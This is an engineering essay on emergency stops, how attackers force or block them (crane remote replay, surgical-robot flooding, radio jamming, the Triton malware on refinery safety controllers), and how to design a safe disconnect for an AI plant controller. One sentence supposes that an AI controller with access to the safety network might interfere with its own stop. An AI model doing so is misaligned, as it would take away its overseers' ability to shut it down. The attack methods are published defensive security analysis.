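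To fix this, PKP PLK is replacing the analogue system with GSM-R, a digital railway network that works much like a mobile phone network but is encrypted and closed to outsiders. Telepolis reported a first stage on eight stretches of line from 14 December 2025, including Gdańsk to Gdynia and much of the line west from Warsaw, and a second stage on eight more planned for 8 March 2026. Neither stage includes a line to Szczecin or Białystok, where the trouble began in 2023. Trains that run beyond the converted lines will presumably need the old radio as well, and as long as a train responds to the old signal, anyone can still use it to stop the train.

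Telepolis says that GSM-R removes the risk of unauthorised stops completely. That's plausible for forged orders on converted lines, but encryption doesn't prevent jamming.

### Remote controls for cranes

Operators control many cranes, hoists and mining machines with a portable radio remote. A receiver on the machine closes a relay to carry out each command. The emergency stop is well designed at the receiving end because it opens two safety relays between the power source and everything else, which cuts power to the load whatever state the other relays are in.

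The radio link had no comparable protection. Andersson and colleagues, all at the security company Trend Micro, read the technical documents of 17 vendors and tested 14 devices from seven of them. They bought controllers from two vendors to test in the laboratory and tested the other five vendors' products at working sites. Driving within a 10 km radius, they found more than a dozen construction sites that used such remotes and got permission to test at eight. They also tested cranes in factories and at transport businesses. Trend Micro (2019) announced the results in January of that year.

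Products from all seven vendors accepted recorded commands as genuine, whereas most remotes for cars and garage doors reject them. The industrial remotes sent a pairing code, but it was meant to keep neighbouring remotes from interfering with one another. The code never changed, and manufacturers had printed it on the case of some devices.

The study treats emergency-stop abuse as a separate class of attack, alongside replaying commands, forging new ones, pairing a rogue transmitter with the machine and reprogramming the controller. An attacker who repeats the stop command can keep a machine off indefinitely or make it appear faulty. The attack worked against all six vendors whose products had an emergency stop. Andersson and colleagues rate it as easy and suggest that criminals could use it to extort site owners, though they had no case of this happening. These machines normally keep no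 log of the commands they receive, so it would be hard to trace the sender or even show that an attack had happened.

More seriously, at every site the researchers could switch the machine back on after its operator had pressed the emergency stop. Where controllers required a passcode, only the operator's handset checked it, and the start command it then sent was as easy to copy as any other. Even if forged stops are harmless, this undermines the case for leaving the link unprotected, because the same missing check lets an attacker cancel a genuine stop while someone is under the load.

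Andersson and colleagues judged the repair easy to write but hard to install. Millions of these controllers are in use, and updating one means reaching the receiver, which is usually at the top of the machine, opening its case and connecting a programmer. Some of the older hardware may be unable to do cryptography at all. One factory had fitted radio control to an overhead crane in 2012 and left it unchanged since. Some vendors released updates, but Autec and Elca had stopped supporting the products that the researchers tested, so the only full repair for those is to replace them.

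### A surgical robot held in emergency stop

The Raven II is a two-armed research robot for remote surgery. Its arms carry out commands that a surgeon sends over a network from a console. To protect the patient, the staff and the machine, its software halts the whole robot if a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden position.

In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) found that the surgical robot they tested accepted commands from any sender on the network. A single forged command for an excessive movement was therefore enough to trigger the emergency stop. By sending such commands repeatedly, the researchers could prevent anyone from resetting the robot, which would have made surgery impossible.

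The attackers in this experiment stopped the robot with an ordinary movement command that its own safety check was bound to reject, not with a stop order. Authenticating only stop orders would not have prevented this, so in a system with automatic trips, every command that can trigger one needs authentication too. Removing the safety check would be worse, because Bonaci and colleagues also took control of the robot's arms, and the check at least limited how the arms could move.

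A crane that loses power can usually sit idle until an engineer arrives, but a patient in the middle of an operation may not be able to wait. Bonaci and colleagues warn that extra time in surgery can have severe consequences, and conclude that an emergency stop can make patients less safe when the system is under attack. The robot in their experiments moved rubber blocks on a pegboard, so the results can't show how much less safe patients would be.

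Bonaci and colleagues also tested the objection that security checks are too slow or too demanding for a machine working in real time. The console sent about 1,000 messages a second. Encrypting the traffic used about 3 megabytes of extra memory and did not noticeably raise processor load. The encryption ran on a separate computer between the console and the robot, so the figures are only a guide to what the robot's own computer would need. Even so, by 2015 limited computing power was a weak reason for leaving such a link unprotected. They called the lack of protection an easily fixed oversight and recommended authentication as the minimum for any remotely operated robot on a public network.

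### Destroying a rocket by radio

If a rocket or a drone goes off course on a test range, a safety officer can end its flight by radio. On a rocket, the command usually sets off explosive charges. This stop is dangerous, yet for decades its main protection was a powerful transmitter.

The standard American flight termination system uses a simple sequence of three tones. The Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002) explains that an FM receiver stays locked on the strongest signal. The ranges therefore transmitted at kilowatts of power, which an intruder would have had to overpower. This protects a vehicle only while it receives its own range's signal more strongly than any other.

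On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk, a large unmanned aircraft, was on a test flight over California while another team tested its own termination signal more than 250 km away. The Global Hawk was flying high enough to receive that signal. Norris reported in *Flight International* that a signal from the aircraft's own ground station kept the termination system from acting, but the aircraft happened to be banking, which briefly cut that signal off. According to TIME's *The Pentagon Capers*, the aircraft could not distinguish the two stations' signals, so it shut down its engine, set its flaps for a spiral and crashed into the desert. The loss came to $45 million. FlightGlobal adds that the rules required teams to coordinate their frequencies only within one training area, and the other team was in a different one.

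An error caused this false stop, but a hostile transmitter could have done the same. *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS) Flight Demonstration and Results* (Tow and Arce, 2008) reports that this stop and another accidental termination in November 2001 prompted the development of an encrypted system. Each command in the new system is meant for a particular vehicle and carries a counter that guards against forgery. A Global Hawk with such a receiver should have rejected the other team's test signal. On 16 October 2007, a test team used the system to terminate an air-to-air missile in flight.

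Delay matters more here than in the other three cases. The Range Commanders Council reports that at Cape Canaveral, the receiver responded 0.26 seconds after the button was pressed in the ordinary mode. In the protected mode, it took 1.06 seconds for flights without a crew and 2.03 seconds for flights with one. A rocket travelling at 1 km a second would cover 0.8 km or 1.8 km in the added time. The protected mode of that period relied on secret sequences of tones, and the other procedures around it may account for much of the delay, so these figures don't show how much delay encryption would add. They do show that range officials already accepted one or two seconds of delay on their most valuable flights in return for some protection against false commands.

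The change took a long time. Tow and Arce list planned equipment purchases at the ranges from 2007 to 2015. A later notice, reported in Defense Daily's *Air Force Pursues Western Range Command Destruct Modernization Effort*, described a plan to bring the system to the Western Range in California by 2020, more than 20 years after the Global Hawk crash. Part of the burden is that staff must keep the secret keys, and the equipment that holds them, in locked cabinets or controlled rooms.

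Encryption also doesn't prevent a false termination that starts inside the vehicle. NASA (2023) warns that the commercial termination units now going into crewed rockets were designed for uncrewed flights and lack the design controls against accidental activation that human spaceflight needs. Many American space launches now use autonomous termination, in which a computer on the rocket decides whether to end the flight. This leaves no radio command to forge or jam, but termination then depends on the rocket's own software and position sensors.

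### The jamming dilemma

Authentication, which shows that a message is genuine, can't ensure that the message arrives. Bonaci and colleagues make the same point about networks, where an attacker can flood a link until genuine commands arrive late or not at all. A designer therefore has to decide in advance what a machine will do when it receives nothing.

If a machine's receiver stops picking up a signal, the cause might be a jammer, a flat battery, a steel wall or an operator who has walked out of range. The receiver cannot distinguish between these causes. The machine can either carry on or stop.

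If it carries on, it stops only when an order arrives. This design can be called *stop on command*. Anyone who jams the link can then prevent a stop for as long as the jamming lasts. If the machine halts instead, the design is stop on silence, and anyone who jams the link can force a stop. Better cryptography does not remove this choice. It does limit what an attacker can do with either design:

| Design | Attacker who can only jam | Attacker who can also forge messages |
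|---|---|---|
| Stop on command | Can block a stop | Can block or force a stop |
| Stop on silence | Can force a stop | Can force or block a stop |

Some industrial remotes send a regular signal to show that the operator is still within range. Andersson and colleagues forged this signal on a controller made by Juuko, and the receiver registered an operator who wasn't there. Stopping a machine when the signal disappears protects against a lost link only if an attacker can't forge the signal.

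With authentication in place, whether a system should stop when it loses contact depends on which does more harm, stopping unnecessarily or continuing when it should have stopped. A warehouse robot that halts whenever it loses contact blocks an aisle, while a surgical robot that does so may leave a patient on the table with the instruments in place. For rockets, the Range Commanders Council describes an optional fail-safe that destroys the vehicle if the signal disappears, which protects people on the ground but would let a jammer bring down a healthy rocket. The Global Hawk's rule was to fly back and land if it lost its monitoring tone, so jamming that tone could end the mission without destroying the aircraft.

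### Time-outs, second channels and local buttons

A machine that stops on silence needs a *time-out*, which is how long the silence must last before the machine stops. Ordinary radio links often fade, so a short time-out causes false stops. Lengthening it reduces them but lets the machine travel further before it brakes.

A driverless truck in a freight yard might move at 5 metres a second (18 km/h) and need 5 metres to brake. A control room sends it an authenticated "all is well" message ten times a second, and the truck brakes after T seconds without one. In the worst case, a jammer cuts the link just as the control room wants to stop the truck. The truck then travels 5T metres before braking and another 5 metres while braking.

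We also assume that the link fades 60 times an hour and that fade lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.2 seconds. The share of fades that outlast the time-out T is then e^(−T/0.2), which gives 60,000 × e^(−5T) false stops per 1,000 hours. For the last column of the table, we assume that one fade in 1,000 is of a longer kind, averaging 10 seconds, such as when the truck passes behind a stack of containers.

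| Time-out | Distance travelled if jammed | False stops per 1,000 hours, short fades only | With a few long fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 4,900 | 5,000 |
| 1 s | 10 m | 400 | 460 |
| 2 s | 15 m | 2.7 | 52 |
| 3 s | 20 m | 0.02 | 44 |

With only short fades, each extra second adds 5 metres and makes false stops about 150 times rarer. Once long fades are included, going from two seconds to three still adds 5 metres but prevents only seven or eight of the 52 false stops. All the inputs are invented, and a real yard would have to measure its own fades, but long fades are likely to cause most false stops in any place full of steel.

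Lengthening the time-out does almost nothing against a deliberate jammer, who only has to transmit for three seconds instead of two. The time-out does limit how long a jammer can delay a needed stop. With a two-second time-out, the truck comes to rest within 15 metres whatever the jammer does. If it stopped only on command, a minute of jamming would let it travel 300 metres. The truck can also use both rules, braking at once when a stop order gets through and relying on the time-out only when none does.

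Both figures improve if the truck starts to brake after half a second without a valid message but speeds up again if messages return before it stops. Stopping takes another two seconds, so the truck travels at most 7.5 metres after losing the link. It slows down briefly about five times an hour but comes to a full stop only about 47 times in 1,000 hours, nearly always because of the long fades.

A careful attacker may disrupt the link without silencing it. When Bonaci and colleagues randomly dropped 90% of the commands to the Raven II, the robot became almost unusable, but about 100 commands still arrived every second, so a time-out would not have triggered. In another test they delayed the messages, and volunteers took on average five times as long to finish a simple task. Delay is a particular problem for stop on silence, because an "all is well" message that arrives ten seconds late may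 no longer be true. The receiver therefore has to reject old messages as well as forged ones. Bonaci and colleagues also propose monitoring the link for unusual losses, which could trigger a slowdown before control becomes impossible.

Suppose the truck receives the messages over two links, brakes for a stop order on either, and treats contact as lost only when both have been silent for half a second. If the links fade independently, the full response causes about four false stops in 1,000 hours, and the truck halts within 7.5 metres if someone jams both. Both figures are much better than those for a single link with a two-second time-out. A jammer has to silence two links to force a stop, and still can't block a stop for longer than the time-out. Under M-out-of-N voting, making a stop harder to force with the same number of channels also made it easier to block, but that calculation assumed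 an attacker who could make a channel send anything. With authentication, an attacker on the link can only silence or delay it.

Two radio links on neighbouring frequencies aren't independent, because one strong jammer or one stack of containers may block both. A wire is better where the machine stays in one place, and infrared is another option. Andersson and colleagues found an infrared receiver on one of about a dozen cranes they examined. The crane accepts radio commands only while its operator is within the infrared beam, which makes forging harder for an attacker who doesn't know what the beam transmits. If the crane also rejects stop commands from outside the beam, it must halt by itself when the beam is lost, or the operator may be unable to stop it.

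Radio jamming can't block a wired button on or near the machine. The button doesn't prevent forced stops, but it makes blocked stop signals less dangerous, which strengthens the case for stop on command where false stops are costly. A train can continue through a gap in radio coverage partly because its driver has a brake. The button is useful only if someone is close enough to press it in time, and most people couldn't catch a driverless truck moving at 5 metres a second. For such vehicles, and for aircraft, the designer has to rely on the time-out and choose a response to lost signal that does little harm if a jammer triggers it.

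## Attacks that disable the stop or take over the safety controller

An attacker can do more by taking over the equipment that carries out a stop order than by forging or jamming the order, which leaves the equipment intact. In a chemical plant, the most powerful part of this equipment is the *safety controller*, the computer at the centre of the safety instrumented system. It applies the voting rule and orders the trip.

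In 2017, intruders installed malware known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident*, it was the fifth known piece of malware written specifically for industrial control systems and the first aimed at a safety system.

### How the attackers reached the controllers

US prosecutors did not name the plant, but Hart Energy notes that earlier accounts identified it as the Petro Rabigh refinery complex on the Red Sea coast. The plant used Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, to protect equipment including its burners and sulphur recovery units. A malfunction there could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. The controller model dated from 2001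 and the plant had used it since 2007, according to Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*.

Engineers reprogram such a controller from a dedicated workstation, and a physical key on the controller has to be in the "program" position. The malware therefore needed access to the safety network and a key that someone had left in that position (AUSCERT, 2018). Either isolating the network or removing the key should have been enough to stop it.

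Petro Rabigh had neither protection in full. The intruders entered the office network through a badly configured firewall, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022). From there they reached a server that stored the plant's historical data, then used stolen login details to reach a workstation connected to the safety controllers. Dark Reading's account of the indictment says some controllers would have required someone to turn the key, but others were already in program mode.

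Accounts differ on how long this took. The indictment's account begins in May 2017. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) wrote a report for Mandiant, the security company that investigated the attack. *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* says that the attackers were in the plant's networks for almost a year before they reached the safety workstation. The indictment may cover only what prosecutors thought they could prove against the defendant.

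### Two trips and a late discovery

On 2 June 2017, the attackers put an early version of Triton on one controller, and within minutes the refinery shut down. Engineers blamed a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after seven days with the attackers still in its network. While the attackers were loading their software, operators saw alarms showing that controllers were in program mode. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the operators dismissed these alarms because the plant's procedures required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day.

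A newer version caused a second shutdown on the evening of 4 August. This one lasted ten days and cost an estimated $938,000 in lost revenue. That seems low for a whole refinery, so the estimate may cover only part of the site or of the loss. Idaho National Laboratory says six controllers started the shutdown, but Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*, a report on the manufacturer's January 2018 disclosure, says two.

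The August trip occurred when program code on the controllers failed a check meant to catch random faults. Each controller has several processors that run the same program and compare their copies. When the comparison failed, the controllers brought the plant to its safe state, as they would after a hardware fault. The attack on the stop had caused a false stop, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware.

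A Schneider Electric director told Control Engineering that the controller had reacted as intended. That accurately describes the shutdown, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so. The intruders had also run their own code on the controller, using a firmware flaw that no one else knew about. Comparing processors can reveal differences between them but not who wrote the program. If the altered code had loaded identically on every processor, the comparison would presumably have found nothing wrong.

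It is therefore hard to judge how close the attackers came to succeeding. Slowik (2022), in *Zeroing in on XENOTIME*, says the reasons for the failure are still not fully understood. The attackers may have built Triton for a slightly different combination of hardware and firmware. Slowik thinks it more likely that they caused the crash by doing something further on the controllers right after installing Triton, but investigators found no trace of this.

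The engineers' misreading of the June trip is understandable. Suppose a plant has 100 safety functions, each with the 0.005 false stops a year calculated earlier for a two-out-of-three (2oo3) design with some common-cause faults. The plant would trip falsely about once every two years, so one unexplained trip would be unremarkable. The chance of another within nine weeks, the interval at Petro Rabigh, would be only about 8%, so the second trip was much better evidence that something unusual was happening.

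Ordinary false stops make an attack easier to miss, because staff get used to explaining stops away. A plant that rarely trips without cause has more reason to investigate when it does, so reducing false stops has some value for security as well as production. Idaho National Laboratory lists 14 signs of the intrusion that staff had a good chance of noticing in the 90 days before the August trip. It compiled the list from public reports, with hindsight, and staff would have had to pick those signs out of everything else the plant's computers were recording.

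### What control of the stop equipment allows

A safety controller must be able to overrule every system beneath it. For example, it must be able to close a fuel valve that an AI and the control loops are holding open. Other automatic systems in the plant normally cannot overrule the safety controller, because they might then prevent it from stopping the plant when necessary.

Anyone who takes over the safety controller can trip a healthy plant at will, or alter the logic so that a real hazard causes no trip, however many sensors detect it. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan*, a report by the US government's ICS-CERT, describes malware that poses the second danger because it could disable, inhibit or modify a process's ability to fail safely.

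An attacker could also combine forced stops with disabling the protection. They could trip the plant repeatedly until the crew lost patience and bypassed the safety function that seemed to be at fault, leaving the plant unprotected. Or they could disable the protection first and force a stop months later, when an emergency elsewhere on the site made a shutdown most harmful. Nobody did either at Petro Rabigh, but the same access would allow both.

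Disabling the trip causes an accident only if something also pushes the process into danger, and an attacker may have to wait a long time for that to happen by chance. If a plant needs the trip once a decade on average, the chance of needing it in any nine-week period is about 2%. If an AI controller drove the plant to the trip point once a month on average, the chance would be about 87%, and the attacker would have little need to tamper with the control system. These rates are invented, but the difference between them is a reason to count how often an AI controller relies on the trip.

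Safety equipment that needs no computer still limits the damage. Trend Micro points out that compromising the safety controllers does not necessarily compromise the safety of the whole system, because mechanical devices remain. For example, the pressure in a vessel itself pushes open a relief valve. Slowik agrees that this protection remains but warns that using it can also be dangerous, since it may mean venting the product in an emergency.

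### What the attackers wanted

Investigators established that Triton ran on the safety controllers and could change them, and that the plant shut down twice. The attackers' purpose is mostly inferred. The Washington Times (2017) reported that in December 2017 Mandiant had only "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident.

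The attackers probably shut down the refinery by accident. Slowik notes that anyone who only wanted to halt it had easier ways to do so. According to Miller and colleagues, the attackers also worked on the controllers outside normal hours, when fewer people were there to react to alarms. After the first shutdown, they returned with a version tailored to the controllers, which they would have had little reason to do if a shutdown had been their goal.

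The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at an institute affiliated with Russia's Ministry of Defence. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing to run normally, which would have enabled them to damage it and injure people nearby. No court has tested these allegations. Slowik observes that the indictment also leaves open who wrote Triton, since it accuses Gladkikh of installing the software and doesn't mention its development.

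Slowik thinks the attackers most likely meant to disable the safety system so that they could then cause real damage by disturbing the ordinary controls. But Miller and colleagues found that the attackers had a foothold in the control system and neither tampered with it nor used it to study how the plant worked. A commentary from SANS, a security training organisation, likewise treats Triton as half of a larger attack, asks where the other half is, and suggests that the refinery may have been merely a test site.

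The attackers could also have wanted a foothold to use later, perhaps as a threat. Slowik finds the choice of target odd, because Russia and Saudi Arabia were negotiating several agreements in 2017, and says that no evidence confirms any particular motive. The evidence does support the conclusion that the attackers wanted lasting control of the safety controllers. The most plausible use of that control is to cause physical damage, but it is unknown whether they planned to do so in 2017.

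According to Dark Reading, the attackers returned to the company's network some weeks after the August shutdown to look for records of how the refinery had responded. Miller and colleagues found the same group at a second critical infrastructure site. The Justice Department alleges that the group tried and failed to break into a US refinery company's computers in 2018. WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among water utilities, relayed a March 2022 FBI notice that the group was still active against the energy sector.

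### Why more people can now reach the safety controller

Anyone who wants to change an isolated safety system has to go to its own workstation. The security company Midnight Blue (2018) describes how safety systems came to be integrated with control systems because this was cheaper and more convenient. Operators can see the safety system's alarms on their normal screens, and engineers can study its records without walking to a cabinet. But an intruder in one system can use a workstation connected to both to get into the other. At Petro Rabigh, there was a path from the office network to the safety system.

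Remote maintenance can give attackers a route in from outside the site. For *Rogue Robots* (2017), Maggi, Quarta and colleagues searched public indexes of internet-connected devices for the routers that suppliers use to service industrial machines remotely. They counted 83,673, of which 5,105 required no authentication. The figures are old and cover routers for many kinds of equipment, so they don't show how many safety controllers an attacker could reach. The researchers also found a flaw in one robot maker's service router that let an intruder read the router's settings without the administrator's password. The manufacturer fixed it.

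An "AI disconnect" interface could give attackers another way into the safety controller. Outside parties, such as the AI's supplier or a monitoring service, might need to disconnect a plant's AI, and designers may be tempted to connect them through the safety controller because it already has authority over the valves. That would give those parties, and anyone who stole their passwords, a route to the plant's last automatic protection, when they only need to switch control from the AI to a fallback controller.

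An interface that can only make that handover is much less useful to an attacker, who could use it to force or block a disconnection but not to disable the pressure trips. If the AI monitor must be able to trip the plant, a pair of wires that is either live or dead is safer than a network link, because an attacker could use the wires to force or withhold that one stop but not to send a new program. Keeping the AI controller off the safety network also matters, because it might interfere with its own stop if it had access to it.

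The direct fixes after Triton were mostly simple. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to remove the controller key and lock it away, show an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode, and clean laptops from other networks before connecting them to the safety network. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* passed on the manufacturer's strong recommendation to upgrade to a newer version of the controller.

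Removing the key is probably the best of these measures, because an intruder on the network cannot turn it. Engineers then have to walk to the controller whenever they need to change the program, which may be why some plants leave the key in place. The alarm is weaker protection. Operators at Petro Rabigh had one, but it didn't help because the plant's procedures treated it as routine.

### Hiding the machine's state from its operator

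When a stop relies on a person to trigger it, an attacker can block it just by convincing that person that there is nothing to stop. Maggi and colleagues studied this on industrial robots, using a type of ABB arm that has to work inside a cage. An operator controls such a robot from a *teach pendant*, a handheld unit with a screen.

Software controls the pendant's display, so an attacker who alters that software can make the pendant show "motors off" while the motors are live. The attacker can also change the robot's state without changing the display. On some collaborative robots, which work beside people without a cage, manual and automatic mode were selected on the screen. An attacker could switch such a robot to automatic and move it at full speed while a worker stood next to it, believing it was in manual mode.

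ABB replied that the mode shown on the pendant is for information only and is not part of the safety system. Regulations require guarding around the space, it said, so anyone who enters in automatic mode triggers a protective stop, whatever the pendant displays. Maggi and colleagues answered that some installations do not follow those regulations, according to a survey of robot users, and that they had carried out their own attacks on such an installation.

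Both points can be true. With proper guarding, a false display does not disable the independent automatic trigger, so the worker's mistake need not cause an injury. Without proper guarding, the stop depends only on the worker's judgement, which the false display can mislead. The experiment therefore shows a danger in badly guarded installations, but gives no reason to think that a false display alone defeats a well-guarded one.

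The emergency stop itself can be attacked on some robots. Maggi and colleagues report that some manufacturers implement the stop button in software or put it on a wireless pendant. An attacker who gets between the pendant and the robot can force a stop or block the operator's stop command. The researchers also describe forcing stops indirectly by repeatedly corrupting the robot's calibration data while it moves. If the controller monitors the arm's speed and position, it halts the arm each time, which keeps the robot unusable. The surgical robot that Bonaci and colleagues held in emergency stop had the same weakness.

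Regular testing doesn't reveal a false display, because the button and the brake both work. Someone working beside a robot may see the arm move, but the crew of a chemical plant can't see the pressure in a vessel and relies on instruments for nearly everything it knows about the plant. A co-founder of the security company Claroty told Insurance Journal (2017) that safety systems "could be fooled to indicate that everything is okay" while hackers damage a plant. If the automatic trip and the operators' screens both take their readings from one compromised controller, neither the trip nor the operators, however many there are, will respond to the danger.

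The remedy is to give the operator a reading that doesn't pass through the suspect computer, such as a mechanical pressure gauge or a lamp wired to the motor's power supply. Similarly, if the AI's own software produces the message "AI disconnected", the crew may believe the fallback controller is running the plant when it isn't. A separate indicator on the switch that selects between the two controllers would let them check.

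## What a stop costs, and when stopping is itself dangerous

A crew that knows what its plant is doing may still hesitate to stop it, because stops are expensive and restarting a plant can be more dangerous than running it. For some machines, such as a walking robot or a car on a fast road, stopping is itself dangerous.

### The cost of one stop

Lost output is usually the easiest part of a stop's cost to estimate. A plant loses output from the trip until its product meets specification again, which can be long after the pumps restart. Material partway through the process may spoil, and molten plastic can set solid in the pipes. A refinery that trips suddenly also burns off gas it can no longer process, which wastes the gas, pollutes the air and may bring a fine.

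Stops also wear out equipment. Hot metal shrinks as it cools, and thick parts cool more slowly than thin ones, so a sudden stop strains the places where they join. Repeated stops can crack the metal there. Even when a faulty sensor caused the stop, staff have to find the fault and inspect the equipment before they restart.

The parts add up as follows:

Cost of one stop = hours of lost production × value of an hour + spoiled material + flaring + wear + inspection + expected cost of a restart accident

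Yearly cost = stops a year × cost of one stop + standing costs

Standing costs are the costs of tests, spare equipment and a crew that can run the plant, which the owner pays even in a year without stops.

The second Triton shutdown at Petro Rabigh cost an estimated $938,000 in lost revenue over ten days. Revenue overstates the loss of production, because a stopped refinery also uses less crude oil, but it leaves out every other item in the formula. At $938,000 per stop, false stops would cost about $470,000 a year at the example plant with 100 two-out-of-three (2oo3) safety functions, which trips falsely about once in two years. With a single sensor for each function, the plant would have about ten false stops a year and lose $9.4 million. Voting needs 200 more sensors, which save money overall if each costs less than about $45,000 a year to own.

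Keeping an emergency stop ready can easily cost more than the stops themselves. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time worker covers about 1,800 of them, so staffing one control-room post around the clock takes about five people. At an assumed $120,000 per worker, the post costs $600,000 a year. An owner who hoped an AI would make the post unnecessary loses that saving if the emergency stop depends on someone being there to take over.

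Stopping a fleet of robotaxis has quite different costs, because there are no hot vessels or half-made product. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, to suspend its service there until the next day. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, puts Waymo's yearly revenue at more than $350 million and its fleet at over 4,000 cars, or roughly $240 per car per day. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the area without power, so a lost day for all of them would have cost about $190,000 in fares. This estimate is rough because the revenue and fleet figures may date from different months, and it leaves out what the stalled cars cost everyone else in the city.

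### Why restarting is dangerous

When a plant is running normally, its flows, levels, temperatures and pressures are steady, and its control loops only have to correct small deviations. A start-up has to establish all of these steady conditions at once. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, warned that operators run many automatic systems by hand during start-up. An AI trained mostly on data from steady running is also unlikely to be reliable then, so people have to do the work.

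*Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, points out that a continuous plant may start up so rarely that its staff have little experience of the steps. Written instructions may be inexact, tanks may be empty, and manual valves may be in the wrong position. Operators may be tired from long hours during the shutdown and under pressure to restart production.

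All the available statistics suggest that start-up is more dangerous than normal running, but estimates of how much vary widely. According to a CSB digest of start-up and shutdown accidents, the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-sponsored body, found that incidents occur five times more often in start-up than in normal operation. That figure comes from a 1995 CCPS handbook that relied on a 1992 survey of large property losses. The digest also cites a 2010 study of refineries in which half of all incidents occurred during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The share is much lower in AIChE's bulletin, where three of 38 major incidents that the CSB had investigated since 1998 happened during the start-up of continuous equipment.

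To compare these figures, we need to know how much of the time plants spend starting up. We assume 1%, or just under four days a year, and 5% for start-ups, shutdowns and other rare operations together. The last column shows how long a plant would have to run normally to face the same risk as in a two-day restart.

| Evidence | Incidents in start-up | Risk per hour, relative to normal running | Equivalent of a two-day restart |
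|---|---|---|---|
| CSB investigations, 1998–2005 | 3 of 38 | 8.5 times | 17 days |
| Refinery study, 2010 | Half, including shutdowns and rare events | 19 times | 38 days |
| CCPS, from 1992 data | Five for each one in normal running | About 500 times | 2.7 years |

The last row assumes that CCPS's "five times more often" compares numbers of incidents. If it compared hourly rates, start-ups would account for only about 5% of incidents, which contradicts CCPS's finding that they account for the majority. The lowest estimate may be too low, because the CSB's 38 cases include accidents at sites with no continuous process to start. The highest estimate is based on losses from before 1992. The true ratio could lie anywhere between these two estimates.

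These ratios also give a value for the last item in the cost of a stop, the risk of an accident during restart. If a plant has one $500 million accident in 10,000 years of normal running, that risk adds between $2,300 and $136,000 to each stop. This is less than the lost production in the Petro Rabigh example, but an accident can also kill people. A forged stop, or even a "safe failure" of a sensor, exposes the crew to a restart they would otherwise have avoided.

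EHS Today's *CSB Urges Oil and Chemical Facilities to Take Special Safety Precautions* reports that three start-up accidents at US petrochemical plants killed 22 people and injured more than 170. Fifteen of them died at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, while operators were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance. The operators pumped in liquid for hours without letting any out, while a faulty level reading indicated that the tower was far from full. The liquid overflowed, escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. More attentive operators might have noticed that nothing was leaving the tower, but the accident also shows how much a start-up depends on instruments set up for normal running.

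Danger can also build up while a plant is stopped. At First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, workers shut down a distillation column and believed it was isolated. It still held 1,200 gallons of a chemical used to make dyes, and steam leaking through manual valves kept heating it. In October 2002, five weeks after the shutdown, the column exploded and injured three people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board advises plants to keep monitoring temperature and pressure in equipment on standby. An emergency stop that cuts power to the instruments as well as the pumps would make this monitoring impossible.

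An abandoned start-up can leave similar hazards. In 2001, mechanical problems during a start-up at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, sent an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic to a holding tank. The plastic decomposed, foamed into the connecting pipes and hardened there, blocking the vent. About 12 hours after the start-up attempt, workers tried to open the tank. Pressure blew the cover off, and the hot plastic killed three of them.

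### When the crew takes over from the AI

Disconnecting an AI avoids all this if the crew can keep the process running, but they may take over the plant in a condition they would not have chosen. AI control can save money by running a process closer to its limits than a person would, which leaves less time to deal with an upset.

A plant might trip automatically when a tank is 90% full. A cautious crew holds the tank at 60%, while an AI holds it at 80% because the process runs more efficiently there. If a fault raises the level by two percentage points a minute, the crew has 15 minutes to react when the tank starts at 60%, but only five when it starts at 80%. A crew that needs eight minutes to work out what is happening could prevent the trip from the lower level but not from the higher one. Disconnecting the AI, which should have been cheap, then leads to an expensive full shutdown. The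 AI therefore has to leave enough margin for the slowest handover the owner expects, which gives up some of the efficiency.

The crew's skill may also fade while the AI does the work. The best evidence comes from aviation, where automation has done most of the flying for decades. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues at NASA tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than usual. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and handle the controls, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position or recognising a failed instrument. If plant operators are similar, they may be slow to judge which valve to move, even though they will remember how to move it.

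Air France flight 447 shows how badly a sudden handover can go. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected because the readings no longer agreed. The aircraft was still flyable, but the confused crew raised its nose until the wings lost lift. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. The autopilot disconnected as designed, but it did so when the crew's own instruments were least reliable. An AI system that disconnects because of bad sensor data is likely to hand over control in the same conditions.

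A chemical plant crew can be just as unprepared for an unfamiliar control system. In August 2008, a vessel exploded during a restart at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two people. The plant had just upgraded its control system, and the CSB found that operators lacked adequate training on it and that staff had not tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart. A crew that returns to manual control after years of AI operation could be unprepared in the same way if the screens and procedures have changed in the meantime.

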